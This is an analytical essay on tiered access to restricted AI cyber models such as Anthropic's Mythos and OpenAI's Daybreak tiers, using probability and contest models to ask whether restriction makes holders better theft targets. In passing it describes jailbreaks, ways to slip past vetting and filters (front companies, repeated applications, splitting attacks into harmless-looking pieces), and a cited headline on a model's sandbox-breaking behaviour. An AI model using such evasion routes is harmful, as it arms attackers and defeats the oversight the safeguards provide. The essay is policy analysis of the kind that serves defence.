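# Limited access as a concentration of risk: does restricting a dangerous capability to a few holders make them better targets?

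## What tiered access is, and the two claims about it

Tiered access means giving different groups of users different levels of an AI model's capability, with the most dangerous level reserved for users the developer has vetted. It became a public controversy in April 2026. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, had trained Claude Mythos Preview, which within a few weeks found thousands of zero-days (software flaws unknown to those who could fix them), including some in every major operating system and web browser. For many of these it also wrote an exploit, the code that uses a flaw to break in. On 7 April, Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it would not release the model to the public. It gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

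Supporters of this arrangement argue that a few dozen companies with security departments are less likely to attack a hospital than a stranger on the open internet is. Critics consider it dangerous because a capability that is now rare, and that attackers would very much like to have, is held by a short list of organisations, eleven of which Anthropic had just named.

### What there is to steal

The capability at issue is dual-use, meaning it can be used for both protection and harm, often through the same action. For example, a hospital's security team and a ransomware gang both want to know where the hospital's software is weak. In this report, a holder is an organisation or person authorised to use the restricted capability, and a potential misuser is anyone who could do serious harm with it, whether or not they would. Restriction is meant to keep these two groups separate. It can't do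 so perfectly, because a holder's employee may turn out to be an insider, someone with authorised access who steals, sells or leaks the capability.

What an attacker could take depends on where the model is stored. A trained model consists of its weights, a very large set of numbers, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer. Some developers publish open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Glasswing instead provides hosted access. The model stays on computers that Anthropic or a cloud provider runs, customers send it requests, and the provider can log those requests and cut a customer off. JPMorganChase can therefore use Mythos without having a copy.

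Theft of the weights is the worst case. The thief has to break into the developer or a company that hosts the model, but afterwards nobody can withdraw the copy or monitor its use. This risk depends little on how many customers have access. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the restricted Mythos and the public Fable are the same underlying model, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards around Fable. A thief who copied those weights would get the dangerous version however many customers Anthropic had approved for it.

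Hijacking an account gives an attacker less but is probably easier, and every additional holder adds accounts to steal. The attacker steals a holder's login, or the API key that identifies the holder's software to the provider, and can then do whatever that holder is allowed to do. The requests still run on the provider's machines and leave a log, so the access lasts until somebody notices.

In resale, a holder or an insider at one sells access to someone else, so no break-in is needed. The sale is part of the black market if it is illegal, and part of the grey market if it breaks the provider's terms without clearly breaking the law. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, forbids approved users of its cyber tools from reselling access or relaying outsiders' requests through their accounts.

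A user of the public version may also bypass the holders by finding a jailbreak, a way of getting past its safeguards. An attacker who can jailbreak Fable has less reason to steal Mythos from a holder.

### Who gets what in late 2026

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations, in over 15 countries, to the few dozen that had access in April. It required each new organisation to meet its security standards before getting access (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The company estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. On 6 October it opened applications to a much wider public through an enlarged Cyber Verification Program with three levels, and moved Glasswing's members into the highest.

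OpenAI started with broader access than Anthropic. It launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, with automated identity checks for individuals, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reports an expansion in April to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) noted the contrast with Anthropic at the time. In August OpenAI introduced two levels, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, and it now treats Daybreak Access and Trusted Access for Cyber as one programme.

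The table gives the rules as they stood at the turn of December, from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and from OpenAI's own help pages.

| Level | Who can hold it | What the developer checks | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Organisations and individuals, no default cap on users | Identity or business registration, the applicant's security work, multi-factor login | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming that a flaw is real |
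| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations only, up to 75 users | Also evidence of a record in offensive testing, staff background checks, company-controlled devices | Authorised break-in tests, exploit development |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations only, up to 25 users | Also an in-depth review together with the US government | Attack tests on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
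| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Identity and intended use; individuals need a physical security key | Fewer refusals on some general models |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations (individuals only by exception) | Separate approval with stronger verification | Specialised cyber models, fewer refusals on the newest general models |
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Cyber | Daybreak Red organisations with a further approval | Also a required security setup | The GPT-6 Cyber model |

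Some of the vetting is fairly light. An independent researcher who wants Defense Access needs a paid plan, a government photo ID, a description of the work and possibly a live selfie, and Anthropic aims to answer in two days. A small testing firm applying for Red Team Access can qualify with a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and one redacted report or client reference. Checks on identity and past work can't establish what an applicant will do next, which is presumably why Anthropic also requires participants, with some exemptions, to let it retain their data to monitor for misuse.

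All three Anthropic levels include Mythos, so by December 2026 the model that Anthropic had thought too dangerous to release was no longer limited to a few dozen companies, although the later versions have safeguards that vary by level. Unblocked offensive use is now what is scarce. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) reports that on Anthropic's own test of multi-stage cyber operations, Claude Opus 5.5 ran into blocks in most trials under Defense Access and in none under Red Team Access.

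Paying is not enough to get access. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists a price of $8 per million input tokens (a token is a short piece of text), down from $25 for Mythos Preview and equal to the price of the public Fable 5.2. OpenAI tells customers that a contract or purchase cannot guarantee Daybreak access. When sellers ration a good by approval and keep its price low, some of the people they turn away will be willing to pay more than the list price.

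Both companies also give a much larger group the results of their models without access to the models themselves. Sixteen firms, including Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike and Cloudflare, belong to OpenAI's Daybreak Cyber Partner Program. They run the models on their clients' systems and hand over the findings, according to Help Net Security's *Your security vendor gets the frontier cyber model, you get the findings*. Anthropic offers Claude Security, a tool that scans a customer's code and suggests patches. After Mythos 5.2 was released on 9 November, Enterprise customers could use the new model for these scans without joining the verification programme, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

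Other changes late in the year tightened control. From 15 December Anthropic no longer allows long-lived API keys, even at the Defense level, and it requires login methods that resist phishing. OpenAI reserved reduced refusals on its newest general models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, for Daybreak Red users, while Blue users kept reduced refusals on older models. Biology has a separate scheme, in which Fable blocks most biology research tasks and researchers can apply for access to Mythos through a Life Sciences Verification Program.

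The US government also has a say in some of these decisions. An executive order of 2 June 2026 created a framework for it to examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Ten days later, after Amazon had warned White House officials of a jailbreak in Fable 5, the administration barred foreign nationals from both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic took both models offline because it could not easily comply otherwise. According to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), on 26 June the government let Mythos 5 return for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, and OpenAI said that only customers with the administration's approval, roughly 20 so far, would get its new GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI objected to making this the long-term default. By November Sol was one of its ordinary models, but the government still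 takes part in reviewing every applicant for Anthropic's Specialized level.

### The claim for restriction

In 2025 policy researchers named the idea behind tiered access "differential access". It means shaping who gets an AI model's cyber capabilities so that defenders gain more than attackers do. The researchers proposed that developers promote weak capabilities as widely as they can and manage access to stronger ones through identity checks and tiers. If a capability would give a poorly funded hacker the powers of a state, developers would deny access by default, with exceptions for a few defenders who can keep it secure and whose work protects many others.

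This claim is stronger than "fewer hands are safer", which would justify giving the model to nobody. It adds that those with access will do work that benefits everyone else. For example, when the maintainers of a widely used operating system fix a flaw that Mythos found, the system's users get the fix, even if they have never heard of Mythos.

Both developers justify tiered access by the limited time defenders have to prepare. Anthropic expected in June that many other companies would have models of the same class within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards against misuse. Glasswing was meant to let defenders find and fix flaws before then. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) argues for a broader programme because attackers will soon use AI at scale, and as many trusted defenders as possible should have it first. Anthropic does not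 regard a short list as the goal either. It wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools.

Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) gives a second reason, which concerns the form of access. It says the risk is greatest when people use the model directly, because a malicious user can try to steer it. Someone who receives only a patch or an alert has much less to misuse. If that is right, developers can spread much of the defensive benefit widely while letting only a few people prompt the model.

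### The claim that restriction concentrates risk

The opposing claim is that restriction makes each holder of the capability a better target, even though it leaves fewer of them. If only a few organisations have a tool that finds flaws nobody else can find, an attacker who gets it gains an advantage over everyone, and will spend accordingly on burglary or bribing employees. People who want the tool but can't get approval will look for someone to sell it to them.

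Parts of this argument predate the models in question. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that openness could guard against a small group monopolising advanced AI, but would also tighten the race between developers and leave the leader less room to slow down for safety. Jeremy Howard, a founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that strict licensing and surveillance of AI models would probably fail or backfire, and would concentrate power in a way that could not last. To extend this argument to theft, one has to add that if a few people hold a great deal of power in a form that others can copy, others will try to copy it.

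Elizabeth Seger and colleagues leaned toward the opposite view in the same year. Their *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) concluded that the risks of releasing the weights of some very capable models may outweigh the benefits, and looked for other ways to achieve those benefits. Tiered access is one such way. The 2025 work on differential access, which supports this approach, acknowledged that the chosen defenders would become valuable targets and called for strict security requirements and continuous monitoring. Both sides expect some attackers to go after the holders, but they disagree about how many will, how often they will succeed, and whether the losses would outweigh the harm that restriction prevents.

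### A different complaint, about power

Much of the criticism in 2026 is about who gets access and how they are chosen. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes organisations that spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview, and security vendors scrambling for a tool that their competitors might get first. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* calls membership of the government's trusted-partner programme possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, objected that appointees were choosing recipients company by company without law, process or oversight.

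Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) makes the fullest case of this kind. It argues that restriction hands control to a few firms and agencies and draws money and attention away from patching and resilience. This argument could be right even if no one ever stole access from a holder. The evidence for it would be about who received approval, on what grounds, and what happened to the competitors who did not. The concentration claim instead needs evidence about whether thieves targeted holders, whether they got in, what stolen access sold for, and what the buyers did with it. A long queue of legitimate applicants shows that access is worth having, but not that anyone will commit a crime to get it.

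The Stimson paper cites an estimate by the researcher Nathan Lambert that open models trail the best closed ones by 6 to 9 months. If that holds for cyber capabilities, a thief's advantage from a stolen account or a stolen copy wears off within a year, and so does the head start that restriction gives defenders.

### What the concentration claim has to show

The prize value, *V*, is what a successful theft is worth to the attacker. Part of *V* is exclusivity, which exists because others, including defenders, lack the capability. The first step in the concentration claim is that scarcity raises *V*, which requires exclusivity to be a large part of *V*. An attacker has less to gain from stealing from a holder if they can jailbreak the public version, build a comparable model or wait for an open one.

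Next, attackers have to respond to the higher *V*. Some may switch from other targets, and some who would not have attacked anyone may start. Neither is certain, since an attacker who picks victims for their weak security could ignore a valuable but well-guarded one.

For restricted access to make holders better targets, their security must also fail to keep up with the attackers' extra effort. A developer with 50 holders can demand more security from each than a developer with 50,000, and if that extra security grows faster than the attackers' effort, restricting access leaves the holders safer than before. But where one failure among many holders is enough to lose the secret, the weakest holder's security matters more than the average.

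Even if all of that holds, the harm has to exceed the harm of wider release. Suppose that a theft has probability *p* during the period of restriction, that it leads to harm *H*ₛ, and that wider release would lead to harm *H*ᵥᵥ. Leaving aside the harms that restriction causes without any theft, such as defenders who wait too long for a tool they need, the claim requires

*p* × *H*ₛ > *H*ᵥᵥ.

With a one-in-ten chance of theft, a theft would have to do more than ten times the harm of wider release for limited access to be riskier. How demanding that is depends equally on the kind of wider release and on what the thief took. *H*ᵥᵥ is low for a public model with safeguards, like Fable, if the safeguards work, and much higher for open weights. A factor of ten is easier to believe for stolen weights, which nobody can take back, than for a hijacked account that the provider can close.

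## How restriction reduces the number of potential misusers

The case for restriction starts from a simple calculation. Suppose that *N* people can use a dangerous capability and that each has the same probability *p* of misusing it in a given year. (Here *p* is the chance that one user misuses the capability, not the chance of a theft as in the formula above.) Each person refrains with probability 1 − *p*. If people act independently of each other, the chance that all of them refrain is (1 − *p*)ᴺ, so the chance of at least one misuse is

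1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

If each user independently has a one-in-a-million chance *p* of misusing the capability, the chance that at least one of a million users will misuse it is about 63%. With 5,000 users, it is about 0.5%. These numbers are illustrative, and the real *p* could be far higher or lower, but a risk that is negligible in any one person can become more likely than not across a large population.

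Cutting *N* does not always lower this probability much. If *p* is one in 100,000, a million users produce ten misuses a year on average, and at least one is practically certain. Halving the number of users halves the average to five, but the chance of at least one misuse is still above 99%. How much that reduction helps depends on the harm. If a single engineered pathogen could start a pandemic, the chance that anybody releases one matters most. A hundred ransomware attacks are much worse than one, so for ransomware the expected number, *N* × *p*, is the better measure.

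For cyber misuse of publicly available models, the chance of at least one misuse is already 100%. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The sample included only accounts with enough detail to classify the activity, so the total number of bans was higher. We can't calculate *p* from this figure, because it leaves out everyone Anthropic failed to catch, and one person may have run several accounts. But since misuse is already happening, nobody can promise that restriction will prevent every attack, so the argument for restricting cyber capabilities has to be that it would make attacks fewer and less serious.

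### Who loses access

The model's least realistic assumption is that everyone has the same *p*. Most people would never attack a hospital, and most of those who would don't know how. Suppose instead that ten people in the million each have a 10% chance of misusing the capability and that everyone else has none. The chance of at least one misuse is then about 65%, close to the earlier figure. If a developer picks 5,000 users at random, it will probably exclude all ten, and the risk falls to about 0.5%, as before. But if all ten are among the 5,000, the risk is still 65%, and the developer has turned away 995,000 harmless people without reducing it. Excluding only those ten would remove the risk entirely and leave 999,990 people with access.

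Going from a million users to 5,000 would divide the expected number of misuses by 200 if developers picked the 5,000 at random. The approved users would have to be 200 times as dangerous as the average person to cancel this benefit completely, which seems unlikely. Some of the benefit probably disappears, though, because developers choose to give the strongest cyber tools to people who know how to break into computers. A certificate in penetration testing (authorised attacks on a client's systems) is evidence of skill, and only indirectly of good intentions.

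The importance of skill is changing, though. Guru and colleagues gave each banned account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the user's threat profile, how much the model contributed and the actual or potential impact. The user's technical sophistication had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The share of accounts with medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. The researchers acknowledge that better detection may explain part of that rise, but they also saw more low- and mid-skilled users getting help with live operations inside a victim's network.

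When an attack took years of training, most people who wanted to carry one out lacked the skill. If a model can supply much of that skill, access to the model becomes the obstacle. Restriction is then more valuable in one respect, because a developer who withholds the model stops people who would once have lacked the skill to attack.

However, some misusers do far more harm than others. The only case that Guru and colleagues describe as reaching the maximum score of 100 was an espionage campaign, disclosed in November 2025, that compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. Its operators had connected Claude to ordinary penetration-testing tools so it could carry out many stages of an attack by itself. An access scheme that kept out hundreds of amateurs but let in this one group would greatly reduce the number of misusers without preventing the most serious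 harm.

### What vetting can and can't filter out

Vetting is supposed to lower *p* among the people who get in. It probably works best on casual misusers, because the people developers most want to exclude will also try hardest to pass. Someone who asks a public model for malware out of spite or curiosity may well give up if the developer asks for a passport. A criminal gang with a particular victim in mind has more reason to persist, and an intelligence agency can set up a real company with real employees to apply for access.

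Fraudulent applicants can get past a fairly good check by trying repeatedly. Suppose reviewers catch 95% of fraudulent applications and a gang submits ten under unrelated identities. If each review is independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. These numbers are again illustrative, and reviewers who notice that the ten applications resemble each other will do better. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days, which is reasonable for an honest researcher who forgot a document but also lets a dishonest applicant correct mistakes.

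Some of the evidence Anthropic wants is harder to fake than the rest. It prefers sources it can check independently, such as a public registry or a certification directory, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. But it asks the organisation itself to attest to its security controls, including staff background checks at the higher levels. An organisation that makes a false statement could lose its access, but only if Anthropic finds out.

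Some uses remain blocked even for users who pass the check. When OpenAI offered its GPT-5.5 model through Trusted Access for Cyber, it continued to block credential theft, malware deployment and attacks on third-party systems. Anthropic still blocks ransomware deployment at the Red Team level. An impostor would therefore have to pass the vetting and then present an attack as permitted work.

### Anthropic's test of its access levels

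Anthropic tested how much the filters block multi-stage cyber operations at each level of access. It ran the same model, Claude Opus 5.5, on the ten challenges of the CyScenarioBench benchmark, with five attempts at each challenge under each setting. The results below are from Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) and, for the last row, ETV Bharat.

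| Setting | Attempts that the filters blocked | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No approved access | 50 of 50, all at the first prompt | 0 of 50 |
| Defense Access | 46 of 50, at some point in the attempt | 4 of 50 |
| Red Team Access | 0 of 50 | 34 of 50 |
| No safeguards | Not applicable | 67.6% |

The model was the same throughout, so the differences in results come from the filters. For users without approval, the filters stopped the model before it could begin. At the Defense level, it succeeded in 8% of attempts, including every attempt that the filters did not interrupt. At the Red Team level, it did as well as it did with no safeguards.

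The pattern fits the vetting fairly well. Defense Access is open to individuals and has the quickest review, so it makes sense that its filters still stop most multi-stage attacks. Red Team Access requires more evidence and takes longer to get. But the pattern also means that, for operations like those in the test, almost all of the protection at the Red Team level comes from approving the right people and watching what they do.

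Even if all fifty attempts were independent, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6%, and five attempts at the same challenge are not independent. Anthropic ran the test itself, and ENTER.CO's *Claude ciberseguridad* points out that it was not an independent audit. The published figures don't show how well the filters would work against a user who rewords a blocked request twenty times or splits an attack into harmless-looking pieces.

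The test also took the user's access level as given, so it provides no evidence about identity fraud. An impostor with Red Team approval would presumably get the same 34 successes in 50 attempts as an honest tester. To measure how often impostors get approved, someone would have to submit fake applications, using forged documents or front companies, and count how many Anthropic accepted. That acceptance rate matters at least as much as the figures in the table. If the vetting rejected nearly every impostor, unblocked access at the Red Team level would be a modest risk. If it accepted one in five, the strict filters on the public version would mainly hinder attackers who didn't apply for Red Team access.

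### Watching a smaller group

Restriction also makes it easier to supervise the people who have access. A security team that can closely review 5,000 accounts a year could cover every user in the smaller population but only 0.5% of a million users. Anthropic's limits on use also help. By default, Anthropic approves an organisation only for security work on its own systems and for independent bug hunting, and work for clients needs separate approval. If an organisation exceeds its user limit, all of its workspaces lose the special access until it is back within the limit.

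Monitoring can cut short a series of misuses, though it can't undo the first, and it may deter people who expect to get caught. In the model, a smaller *N* lowers *p*. This is an advantage over simply excluding people, but it depends partly on having records to examine, so it is weaker for the organisations that Anthropic exempts from data retention.

Restricting access leaves fewer accounts to watch, but each one is harder to judge because approved users are supposed to behave like attackers. Guru and colleagues found that the strongest sign of a high-risk account was lateral movement, meaning the use of one compromised machine to reach others on the same network. The 54 accounts that used Claude for this had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all 832 accounts. But lateral movement is also an ordinary part of simulated attacks, which Red Team Access is meant to support.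 A request for help with it is suspicious on the public version of a model, but from an approved tester it may only mean that work has started. The developer then has to find out whether the network's owner has given the tester permission.

### Misuse by people who mean well

People can cause harm without intending to. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) analysed groups in which any member can take some step alone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. They assumed that every member wants what is best for everybody. Each member estimates the value of the step, with some error, and acts if the estimate is positive. If the step is harmful, most members may recognise this, but one who is too optimistic will still take it. A larger group is more likely to include such a person. Bostrom and colleagues call this the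 unilateralist's curse.

The formula is again 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ, but *p* is now the chance that a well-meaning person mistakes a harmful step for a good one. In their example, the step has a true value of −1, and people's errors in estimating that value follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Each person then has about a 16% chance of thinking the step is good, and with only four people the chance that somebody acts is about 50%. Honest misjudgement can therefore be a problem even in groups far too small to be likely to include a criminal.

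One of their historical cases is the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, only four governments are thought to have known how it worked, and each had decided to keep the secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy was doing more harm than good. A holder of a restricted AI model could make a similar choice. For example, a researcher might publish a working exploit before most users have installed the patch, believing that publicity will make them install it sooner.

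Restriction reduces this risk by reducing *N*, and it makes the remedies more practical. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that members of such a group should discuss the decision, take a vote, or act alone only if the step looks clearly rather than slightly good. In one version of their model, the best policy is to act only if the step's estimated value is above 0.54 in a group of two, or above 1 in a group of four. Most of these remedies are impractical for a million anonymous users, but fifty named organisations can agree on a rule for when to publish exploits, and the developer can write it into their contracts.

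The same reasoning suggests a limit to what one cautious developer can achieve. If several companies have similarly capable models and each decides separately whether to release its own, the most optimistic company determines whether the public gets access. The situation is probably worse than in the original theoretical model, since the companies also want to make money. If a competitor gives the same people an equivalent model, Anthropic's restrictions do little to reduce the number of potential misusers.

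Bostrom and colleagues themselves raise an objection to the whole idea, which is that many people in history who acted against the judgement of their peers did a lot of good. They mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most others with the same clearance presumably thought he shouldn't. The essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* emphasizes this concession. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies may have discouraged independent action so strongly that some extra recklessness was useful.

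I think the objection also has some force against tiered access, though an outsider with an unusual idea is a closer example than a whistleblower. Such a person may find a flaw that none of the approved organisations thought to look for. A smaller *N* excludes them along with the reckless, but the basic model includes only the harm that excluded people would have done.

### Whether people switch to something else

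So far the model treats a person without access as harmless. But someone who can't use the best AI model might use another one, or attack in some other way. Criminologists call this displacement, and it was long a standard objection to crime prevention, since better locks on one street might only send burglars to the next.

Research on crime prevention suggests that making a crime harder to commit can reduce crime overall, even when some of it moves elsewhere. In *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, Guerette and Bowers (2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which means making a particular crime harder or riskier to commit. The evaluations contained 574 observations that could show whether crime had moved. Crime was displaced in 26% of them, and in 27% it also fell outside the area or type of crime that the project had targeted.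 In the 13 studies that allowed an estimate of the overall effect, when crime moved to other places, the increase there tended to be smaller than the reduction that the project had achieved.

The 26% is a share of observations, not the share of offenders who switched, and one evaluation could supply several observations. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* explains that two reviewers independently recorded whether the evidence was "consistent with" displacement or a wider benefit, and recommends using the rates as a general guide. In a later review of policing focused on particular places, *Spatial Displacement And Diffusion Of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives*, Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011) similarly concluded that displacement was "far from inevitable" and that a benefit to surrounding areas was more likely, though they could not test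 all of their findings statistically.

It is unclear how well this carries over to AI. A burglar who moves to another neighbourhood has to learn its streets and routines, and may decide the move isn't worth the trouble. Someone rejected by one AI company can try another without leaving their desk. Researchers can also count burglaries on the next street more easily than they can detect that a hacker has switched tools. I therefore expect more displacement among would-be cyberattackers than the 26% suggests, especially among those who attack for a living.

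Explosives precursors, the ordinary chemicals people use to make bombs, are a closer comparison because they are also dual-use. The European Union bans sales of several of them above certain concentrations to unlicensed members of the public, but professionals can still buy them. Sellers must report suspicious transactions within 24 hours. Such rules should stop an impulsive buyer, but a patient one can pose as a professional. Before the 2011 Oslo bombing, Anders Behring Breivik registered a farming business and bought fertiliser through it. Bomb-makers can also change ingredients. After Afghanistan banned ammonium nitrate fertiliser in 2010, insurgents increasingly used potassium chlorate, an industrial chemical. These cases show that people can get around controls, but not how many others gave up. Bombings in Europe are also so rare that it would be hard to attribute a decline to the rules.

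Restriction can help even when excluded people switch to another model, because the substitute may be worse. Suppose half of those whom a developer excludes switch to a weaker model, perhaps an open-weight one, and each does 40% as much harm with it as they would have done with the restricted model. The excluded group then does 20% of the harm it would otherwise have done, so restriction has prevented 80%. If everyone switches and each does 90% as much harm, restriction prevents only 10%. The benefit therefore depends on how far the restricted model is ahead of the models anyone can get.

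An average like this can hide the most important cases. People who give up when a developer turns them away would probably not have done the worst damage. A determined group may decide that no public substitute is good enough and look for a way to use a holder's account instead. The formula with *N* and *p* leaves out such groups because it counts only the people the developer gave access to.

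## How scarcity changes what an attacker gains

A group that considers robbing a holder has to weigh what the theft is worth against what it will cost. Economists model this kind of struggle as a contest, in which each side spends effort, and more effort raises the chance of winning without guaranteeing it. The economist Gordon Tullock used a simple version in 1980 to study lobbying. If the attacker puts in effort *a* and the holder puts in defence *d*, both measured in money, the theft succeeds with probability

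*a* / (*a* + *d*).

An attacker who spends a third as much as the holder therefore succeeds one time in four. Skaperdas derived this formula from a few general assumptions about contests in *Contest success functions* (1996). Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya call it the workhorse of the economics of conflict in *Contest Functions*. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a survey of games about dividing forces between battlefields, recommends it for cybersecurity investment problems.

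### How hard the attacker tries

Suppose the attacker values the capability at *V*. The expected profit from an attack is the prize times the chance of winning it, minus the effort:

*V* × *a* / (*a* + *d*) − *a*.

Setting the derivative with respect to *a* to zero gives (*a* + *d*)² = *Vd*, so the attacker's best effort is

*a* = √(*Vd*) − *d*,

provided that *V* is greater than *d*. If the holder spends at least as much on defence as the prize is worth to the attacker, no attack pays. Otherwise, the attacker's best effort leads to a successful theft with probability

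1 − √(*d*/*V*).

The table works this out for three cases. The numbers are illustrative, and the unit could be a million dollars.

| Prize *V* | Defence *d* | Attacker's best effort *a* | Chance of theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 25 | 5 | About 17% |
| 100 | 25 | 25 | 50% |
| 100 | 64 | 16 | 20% |

When the prize rises from 36 to 100 and the defence stays the same, the attacker spends five times as much and the chance of theft triples. Raising the defence to 64 lowers that chance to 20%.

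The chance of theft here depends only on the ratio of defence to prize. A prize of 1,000 with a defence of 250 is as likely to be stolen as a prize of 100 with a defence of 25. To keep the chance of theft at 17% when the prize grows from 36 to 100, the holder must raise its defence by the same factor, to about 69. A high prize alone therefore doesn't show that a holder is in more danger. Restriction makes the holders less safe only if it raises the prize by a larger factor than it raises their security.

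That result depends on the form of the contest. Jia and colleagues note that the ratio form is convenient to analyse, which probably explains its popularity, and they describe other forms in which the outcome depends on the difference between the two efforts. They also discuss an exponent that sets how sensitive the contest is to effort. An attacker who spends a fifth as much as the holder wins one time in six with an exponent of 1, as in the formula above, but one time in 26 with an exponent of 2. The formula is therefore better for working out whether the risk rises or falls than for predicting the number of thefts.

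The risk of theft depends on the cost of attacking as well as the value of the prize. *Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation* (2026) uses a version of the contest in which each player has its own cost per unit of effort. If the attacker's cost is *c*, the chance of theft becomes 1 − √(*cd*/*V*), so halving the cost has the same effect as doubling the prize. AI tools that make break-ins cheaper would therefore increase the risk to holders even if the restricted model became no more valuable.

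Stronger defence does not always mean fewer attacks, either. For a prize of 100, the attacker's best effort is 16 against a defence of 4, 25 against a defence of 25, and 16 again against a defence of 64, while the chance of theft falls from 80% to 50% to 20%. Effort is low against the weakest defence because the thief hardly has to try. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, in which a defender who can't afford full deterrence may provoke heavy spending by the attacker if it invests only a little. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) finds a related effect, in which an attacker gains more from AI that wears down defences when there is more defence to wear down. A holder that suffers many attempts may therefore have better security than one that suffers few.

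Scarcity can also attract attackers who would otherwise have stayed away. In an example from the 2022 paper, a single attempt costs the attacker $10,000 and success pays $100,000, so an attempt is worth making only if its chance of success is above 10%. If scarcity raised the payoff to $1 million, the chance would only need to be above 1%.

### Whether a holder will pay for enough security

A holder acting in its own interest may not increase its defence as the prize grows. Suppose a theft would cost the holder 100, and that it chooses its defence first, knowing how the attacker will respond. It wants to minimise its total expected cost, which is

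*d* + 100 × (1 − √(*d*/*V*)).

If the prize is worth 36 to the attacker, the holder does best by spending 36, which deters the attack. If the prize is worth 100 to the attacker, deterrence would cost 100, and the holder does best by spending 25 and accepting a 50% chance of theft. The holder spends less when the prize is worth more to the attacker because each unit of defence reduces the risk by less.

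This happens because an attacker now gains more from a theft, while the holder loses no more than before. That assumption is quite realistic for a stolen account. If a gang uses a bank's Mythos account to attack a hospital, the bank may lose its access and some of its reputation, but most of the harm falls on the hospital. The calculation supports the claim that restricting access concentrates risk when a developer leaves security to its customers. This is less of a problem when the developer sets minimum security requirements, as Anthropic does, provided that the requirements rise with the value of what the customers hold.

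### Usefulness and exclusivity

The value of the prize includes both exclusivity, which comes from restricting access, and usefulness, which is what an attacker could do with the capability even if everyone else had it too. Suppose usefulness makes up 36 of a prize of 100 and exclusivity the other 64. If everyone but the attacker already had the model, the attacker would value a theft at 36 and, against a defence of 25, would succeed about 17% of the time. If hardly anyone had it, the attacker would value the theft at the full 100 and succeed half the time against the same defence. The split between usefulness and exclusivity depends on the attacker.

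A stolen model is probably valuable to a spy service mainly because few others have it. The service may want to read a foreign ministry's email for years, but it can use a flaw in the ministry's software only until someone fixes it. If the ministry or its software supplier runs the same model on the same code, they will probably find many of the same flaws. The service also has a strong reason to keep its theft secret. But it has much less to gain from stealing a model if its own country has one of similar strength.

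The advantage a thief gains from exclusivity also depends on the victim. Someone who stole Mythos Preview in April would have had little of that advantage against Apple or Microsoft, which had the model themselves. After members of an online forum got into Mythos Preview through a vendor's credentials, the trade article *What Anthropic's Mythos Means to Manufacturing* included comments from John Gallagher of the security company Viakoo. He argued that a known list of holders would direct attackers towards everyone else, particularly operators of industrial equipment with unusual operating systems. This is a vendor's opinion, but exclusivity does imply that the organisations most exposed to a theft may be those that never had access.

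A ransomware gang cares more about whether a flaw is useful than whether it is secret, because it can exploit a known flaw if enough victims haven't fixed it. Gallagher called early access to Mythos Preview the most valuable prize cybercriminals had ever had, but Nicole Carignan of the security company Darktrace replied in effect that attackers "need a system with sufficient capability", not this one in particular.

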